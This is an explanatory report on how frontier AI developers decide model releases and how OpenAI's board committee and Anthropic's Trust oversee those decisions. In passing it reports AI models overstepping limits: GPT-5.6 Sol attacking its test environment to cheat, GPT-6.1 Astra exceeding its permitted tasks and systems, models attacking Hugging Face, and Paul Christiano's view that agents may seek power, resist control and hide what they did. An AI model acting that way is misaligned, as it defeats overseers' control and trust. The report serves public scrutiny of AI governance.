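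At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Until July, every employee with ordinary clearance received it, but most now get a lightly redacted version. An outside review is compulsory only when a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The Trust can also order a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, by which time it may already have released the model.

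### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' 2025 frameworks describe the decision in less detail. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous capability. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. One of the company's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate. Meta sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. It promises to hold back a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk, and to stop developing a critical-risk one.

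xAI relies more on fixed test scores. For example, it will release a model only if the model lies less than half the time on a particular honesty test. A numerical limit is easy to check and hard to reinterpret on the eve of a launch. But a model can meet the limit and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure, and developers can train a model to do well on a test they know.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
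|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Own staff, with outside testers if OpenAI sees a need | Own experts, with outside testers if appropriate | Own staff, with some outside testers | Own staff and outside experts | Own staff, mainly on fixed benchmarks |
| Writes the report | Staff | Internal experts | Staff | Staff | Not specified |
| Reviews and advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, usually with outside experts | Safety councils | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Risk owners, each for one risk |
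| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, such as a safety council | A leadership team | Not specified |
| Hears of the decision or danger | The SSC | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees | Governments, if a serious public risk remains | Not specified | Police, in an emergency |
| Can overrule | The board | Not specified, but the board and Trust must approve a case based on marginal risk | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
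| Publishes | Results, reasons and safeguards for major releases | A redacted Risk Report | Model cards and safety reports | Model cards and research papers | Test results |

### Clauses about competitors

Most of these companies allow themselves to relax their rules if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

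OpenAI's SAG also considers the risk from models that other companies have already released whenever it reviews a new model's safeguards. This can make the new model look more acceptable without any formal change that OpenAI would have to announce.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it may adopt its planned protections only if other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's critical risk level covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might fall below that level because another company had already released one just as dangerous.

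The argument for such clauses is that withholding a capability protects nobody if criminals can get it elsewhere. It is strongest when the alternative is an exact substitute, such as a freely downloadable model that is equally capable and has no safeguards. It is weaker for two commercial models with different weaknesses, because attackers who fail with one can try the other. Another problem is that if one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its own to just above that level, and a third can then cite both as justification.

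### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, whatever its competitors did.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take on its own from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay work on highly capable models, which it defines as those that can automate AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it may resume if it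 loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until it matches them.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

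The company also found its old rules hard to apply. It had tried to list the exact safeguards that future models would need, but concluded that such lists were too rigid. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this had become harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

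Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Two commenters disagreed about whether Holden Karnofsky's position had been consistent over time. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had earlier written a report in favour of "if-then commitments", which are promises to put particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular capability, and to delay work if necessary.

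The objection has force because a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, and a company that will pause only when it has little to lose has promised very little. Anthropic could reply that a pause achieves nothing if others quickly catch up, which may be true. But that reply depends on the world being better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing.

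One advantage of the new policy is that Anthropic can admit that a risk is high without automatically having to pause. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force the company to stop work, which gave its staff a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. GovAI notes that the company can now tell the public that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable, even while it continues its own work. Such a warning could help governments decide whether to act, but it doesn't make the model safer. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

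### Classing GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI faced the hardest case so far under its procedure in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

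On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

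A model is classified as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI's published evidence fits the first definition better, although a browser and an operating system are a small sample of "many" systems. The company therefore seems to have interpreted its own threshold cautiously, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

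#### What the framework required

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development, but continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It can argue that it had not yet classed the model as Critical, and that the new safeguards were in place by the time it did. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards and extreme caution with models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical.

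A bigger problem is that the published framework had no standard for Critical models. It describes security practices and example safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledged that the company needed an approach that went beyond the framework and promised to revise it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, and the list of OpenAI's safety posts from 7 October to 9 November contains no replacement. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed while it was preparing one for release.

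#### The release and its safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations received it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses many cyber requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

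OpenAI published some evidence that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on separate software that can detect and block misuse. Another test gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests itself, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

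OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient under its framework, but *Path to Astra* doesn't name anyone who made that judgement or mention what the SAG recommended. The framework assigned the decision to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he had designated. On the day OpenAI announced its conclusion, it was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, which works on AI governance, credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, including of facts that hurt the company. But it objects that Critical is "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders can't tell whether another company would have classified Astra the same way, or would have released it.

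In August, OpenAI set a stricter default for training than for release. When its monitoring software reports that a model has probably broken an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the release stage, the chief executive may decide to go ahead despite unresolved doubt.

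### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Far less is public about the decision on Astra's successor. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards, but didn't say who made the decision or whether the SAG had recommended it.

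The problem was alignment, which the framework treats less strictly than capability. It sets no minimum alignment score for release. If a model is rated High or Critical in any category, OpenAI must assess the safeguards against the model itself causing severe harm. The company can argue that the model follows instructions reliably, that monitoring would catch bad behaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do damage. Evidence that a model exceeds its permissions undermines the first argument but does not necessarily defeat the other two.

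The framework therefore gave OpenAI good reason to delay GPT-6.1 Astra but probably didn't require it to. That makes the decision more impressive, since management gave up a planned launch when it might have argued for going ahead. But a different chief executive could have released the model under the same rules. Recent public incidents had made caution easier.

OpenAI continued with the rest of the product line after the decision. On 26 October, it published safety information for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addendum to its report on GPT-6 Astra. A company can reasonably reuse earlier work for a similar model, as long as it tests again for the problem that led it to shelve the other one.

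### How the procedure fails

#### Late changes to the thresholds

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for protecting its more dangerous models against theft. The standard already did not cover theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not cover theft by any sophisticated insider, or by any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

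Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting dangerous help from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the model's safeguards than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have found the argument convincing if the company could have met the stricter standard in time.

Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. One test for crossing it is whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. The July version makes clear that a model doesn't cross the threshold on this test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to identify a runaway acceleration, which had proved hard to define. However, the same threshold triggers compulsory outside review and the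 promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead, so a narrower definition postpones both.

Companies need to correct bad thresholds, and a rule from 2023 may make little sense for a model built in 2026. A developer could apply each change only to models it hasn't begun testing, unless the change makes the rule stricter. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the SAG recommends changes and management decides.

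#### Tests cut short

Good tests take time, because testers have to learn how to get the most out of a new model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people testing a forthcoming OpenAI model had less than a week, while one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

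Automated tests can cover more in a week than people can, but they mainly check for dangers that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Anthropic reported similar shortcomings in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then changed the policy to allow six months between tests instead of three, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is reasonable, and the company deserves credit for publishing its failures, but the change also made the rule easier to meet.

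#### Decision-makers who own the launch date

The chief executive of a frontier developer sets or approves the launch schedule, answers to investors for revenue and makes the final judgement on risk. At OpenAI, one person can do all three. A chief executive who has promised customers a new model in October will find it harder to believe a worrying test result in September, and everyone who wrote the test report knows that the chief executive would prefer a reassuring conclusion.

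Anthropic's second signature reduces this problem if the Responsible Scaling Officer is independent of the research under review. Companies could reduce it further by setting a minimum testing period that starts only when the final version of the model is ready, and by not announcing a launch date until the reviewers have made their recommendation in writing. None of the five frameworks contains such a rule.

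## Giving a board committee power over releases at OpenAI

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release that OpenAI's chief executive has approved. The directors of this nonprofit have always held strong legal powers over the business it controls. In November 2023 they used the strongest one and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave.

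### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote in choosing the directors. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A simple majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

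By autumn 2023, three directors had left and six remained. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They gave the public little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

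On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that he thought unfair to OpenAI. Courthouse News reports that, in a deposition jurors watched in 2026, she described the nonprofit's mission as "deeply related" to safety. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model and had fostered a "culture of lying".

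The company's account is based on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, of which OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work or its finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, cited these findings when he answered Toner.

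Toner's complaint doesn't depend on any one product having been dangerous. Part-time directors learn about safety mainly from the chief executive, so they can't oversee it if they no longer believe him. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance called by Elon Musk's lawyers in 2026, took a similar view. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and that it can't accept one who skips a safety review and misleads others about it. Schizer was answering questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts, so his testimony supports the principle but doesn't show that Altman did these things.

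In 2023 the directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but little other leverage. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, heard of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and they pressed for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.

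The employees stood to lose a lot of money, but some of them also thought the board was about to wreck the company. In their letter, they accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety policy at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from disintegrating.

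On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo still has a seat, as Inside Philanthropy notes. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The old board had complete legal authority, but it gave the people it depended on no reason to accept its decision to remove the chief executive. They would give up much less if a committee delayed one launch. The chief executive would stay, employees would keep their jobs and shares, and customers would get the model later.

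### How the committee got its power

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI, and Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI's board announced a safety committee later that month. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman himself (OpenAI, 2024), along with five of the company's technical leaders. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined the committee in June.

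Fortune (2024) questioned at the time whether the committee could check Altman, the chief executive, since he and several of his subordinates sat on it. In September 2024 the board reorganised the committee. Altman, Taylor and the technical leaders left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

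That power still came only from a board resolution, which the board could rescind. The power became harder to remove when OpenAI needed the consent of two state officials.

### What the California memorandum provides

OpenAI wanted to avoid objections from two attorneys general when it restructured its for-profit arm. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After both officials pressed it, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*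 (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced closely matching conditions the next day.

Clause 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and preserves the powers it received in September 2024. It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the model, so it doesn't have to show that management broke the Preparedness Framework. Kolter told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. But OpenAI must now notify Bonta before any material change to that authority.

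The memorandum leaves unclear how far the approval right extends. Clause 9 covers the development and deployment of models, while clause 11 mentions only releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a September update from a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the 2024 resolution, or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. A chief executive could argue that a test inside the company isn't a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so this may be the most important gap in the memorandum.

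The committee's right to information belongs mainly to its chair, Zico Kolter. Clause 10 lets him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company regularly gives its directors, and any further AI safety information it shares with them. If managers keep bad test results from the directors, as Blue Bell's managers did, the clause doesn't entitle Kolter to see those results either, so the committee would have to know enough to ask for them.

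The committee relies on clause 13 for staff, which requires the company to lend the nonprofit the employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. In September 2026, the coalition found no public sign that anyone had used the clause to hire people to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to work on its charitable grants, and still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

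Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A handful of part-time directors have to judge that work. They have no analysts of their own, so they depend on reports from people who work for management. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on resources, so it can't blame the company for the lack of analysts.

#### Putting safety before financial interests

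A PBC's directors can usually rank profit and public purpose as they like, but on safety and security issues Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter, and the coalition considers it the most important concession the two attorneys general won.

The rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. A director who wants to launch can argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to serve humanity, and that it needs revenue to stay ahead. To show a breach, someone would have to prove what the directors were thinking when they voted.

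The wording of the mission matters more now that the mission is the only permitted standard. OpenAI's tax filings used to say its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing to make a financial return. A filing covering 2024 dropped "safely" and the phrase about returns, and says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which a campaign published in November 2026, describes the change as part of a longer retreat from safety.

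A description in a tax filing doesn't change a nonprofit's legal purpose. Clause 3 ties the company's mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and in October 2025 Jennings's office still described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. It would also be hard to argue that unsafe AI benefits all of humanity. But removing the word made the company's priorities less explicit just before it planned to sell shares to the public.

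#### Who can enforce the agreement

The memorandum is between Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit. A court in San Francisco resolves disputes between them, and neither party can end the agreement alone. It sets no fines. Members of the public, employees and shareholders cannot enforce it, so its effect depends on how closely an elected official watches the company.

Bonta has some ways to monitor OpenAI. Its senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. He gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and he can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. In September 2026, his office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

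The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, and under clause 2 its own board decides whether to give them up. Bonta would receive notice, but the memorandum itself gives him no veto, although he keeps his ordinary powers over charities.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first plan. Other critics worried about who would exercise the nonprofit's powers. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

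### Counting the independent directors

The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The overlap between the two boards weakens this check. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. In September Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to keep AI under human control, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's.

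| Date | Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board | SSC members without a seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| End of July 2026 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| From 9 September 2026 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The last figure for the committee assumes that D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members. If the committee decides by majority, the default in Delaware, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of one of those three to halt a release. On the full board, they would need the votes of four of the other nine members. The memorandum protects the committee's authority but doesn't protect its members from replacement, so a hostile majority on the Foundation's board could replace them without reducing the committee's powers.

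Clause 14 required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement. California's version leaves some room for doubt because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025 and would have had to give up a seat on the company's board. Delaware's version requires only two directors, including the chair, without seats on the company's board, and Christiano plainly satisfies it. If Bonta had insisted on the literal reading, the overlap between the two boards would have shrunk by one director.

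Directors can have ties to OpenAI other than a seat on the company's board. The Not For Private Gain coalition lists six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having business links to OpenAI or its market, and D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee. By that measure, three of the committee's four members at the time had no such links, compared with four of the ten directors on the full board. This makes the committee look much more independent than the count of board seats does.

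### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked at the US government centre that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation made him a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

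Christiano joined the OpenAI board because he thinks the danger from AI is close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argues that AI may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better automated researchers. He thinks this loop could, within six months, produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach an agent to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done. He thinks recent incidents show that this problem is more than theoretical.

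Unless alignment improves before developers build systems far more capable than people, he expects humanity to lose control permanently and thinks most people could die. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He thinks that would take coordination between governments, but that a single developer can still do a lot by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary.

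Christiano says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. Christiano may have been sincere and the company may have wanted the publicity. The appointment also gives him leverage, because a director with his reputation would seriously damage the company by resigning over a launch, and managers know that when he asks for more time. This leverage depends on his willingness to resign, which he could do only once.

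### Outside holdings and the Musk trial

Much of the evidence about conflicts of interest came out in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites court filings and press reports. His largest stake, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum. Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs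 Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain adds that D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, and that Vélez and Vince run banks that buy from OpenAI.

These holdings bear directly on release decisions because a long delay could cost several directors money even if they owned no OpenAI shares. OpenAI buys chips and power to train and sell new models, and Sierra's product gets better when OpenAI's does. D'Angelo's case matters most, since he sits on the committee that can order a delay. These facts don't prove wrongdoing. Delaware law permits a deal in which a director has an interest if informed directors without one approve it in good faith, and investors who know the AI industry well tend to own parts of it. The campaign that compiled the list also wants the attorneys general to act against OpenAI.

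Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who is an employee, so the board can easily conclude that it complies. Clause 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer helps to teach it.

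In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so they never decided whether he was right about the company. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk had sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. He said he would appeal. His separate antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

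OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified for the company that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity, and one of them pointed to the value it had created for the nonprofit, about $200 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A charity can become far richer while losing some control over its business, so the figure answers only part of Musk's complaint. With his claims dismissed, the attorneys general remain best placed to hold the nonprofit to its purpose.

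### For and against overlapping boards

The best argument for putting the same people on both boards is that they know what the company is doing. Directors of the company see its budget, research plans and contracts. A separate nonprofit board would learn of these later, from managers who choose what to pass on. Toner's board, for example, found out about ChatGPT from Twitter. Shared directors can also keep the two organisations to one strategy. If the nonprofit wanted slower releases while the company had promised investors faster ones, the disagreement could end in another crisis like that of November 2023.

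However, people are poor judges of their own decisions. The Foundation is supposed to replace the company's board if it neglects a danger, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on that board and would be voting to remove themselves. The same nine approve the company's budget, which depends on launches, and also decide, as trustees of a charity, whether launches are going too fast. Clause 8 gives them the same duty in both roles on safety matters, but it doesn't help with decisions they class as ordinary business, such as how much computing power to promise customers.

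Committee members could get the information they need with less overlap. Kolter and Christiano both attend the company's board meetings as observers, without a vote. They can learn most of what the directors learn without sharing responsibility for the company's commercial plans. OpenAI could give the same status to the other three committee members, or at least two of them, which would leave a majority of the committee without company seats. A few shared directors on the full board would be enough to coordinate strategy. Anthropic's Trust separates the roles further, since its trustees elect directors but don't sit on the board.

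### The releases it has delayed

There is no public case of the committee blocking a release outright, but Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

In the testimony that has been reported, he didn't name the models, the dangers or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee held up a major launch for a month or a minor one for two days. A request that management accepts without argument also gives little evidence of what would happen if management refused one. The committee's contract should settle that conflict in the committee's favour, but OpenAI's employees and investors might not support it. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion,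 about ten times its valuation in November 2023.

The committee's role in OpenAI's more recent decisions has been unclear. TechCrunch says the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's account of that launch doesn't describe a vote. TechCrunch also reported in September that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on that summer's incidents. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Management may have acted before the committee had to, as often happens when a check works well, or the committee may have had little to do with it.

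OpenAI could easily clear this up in the report on its progress towards the mission, which Clause 17 requires it to publish at least once a year. The report could list each release the committee reviewed, what the committee asked for, how long the launch was delayed and how each member voted.

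## Dividing votes between founders, trustees and investors

A majority of a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, so the people who elect most of the directors can bring about a dismissal. Those people usually own most of the company, but a company with several classes of shares can give this power to someone who owns little or none of it. It can attach ten votes to some shares and none to others, or let the holders of one class fill particular board seats. OpenAI gives this power to its nonprofit. Anthropic divides it among a group of trustees, its seven co-founders and its investors, and had to explain the division publicly when it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026.

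### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, which pursues a stated aim rather than enriching particular people. The Trust holds a special share, Class T, which carries no right to profits and generally no vote on ordinary business, but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Under the original plan, the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, gain more seats as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and have a majority within four years. The company can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public cannot.

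Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms. This keeps investors and executives out of the choice, but nobody can easily correct the trustees if they stray from the Trust's purpose or stop paying attention. Trustees may not own shares, but they can receive a fee, and whoever sets the fee has some leverage over them.

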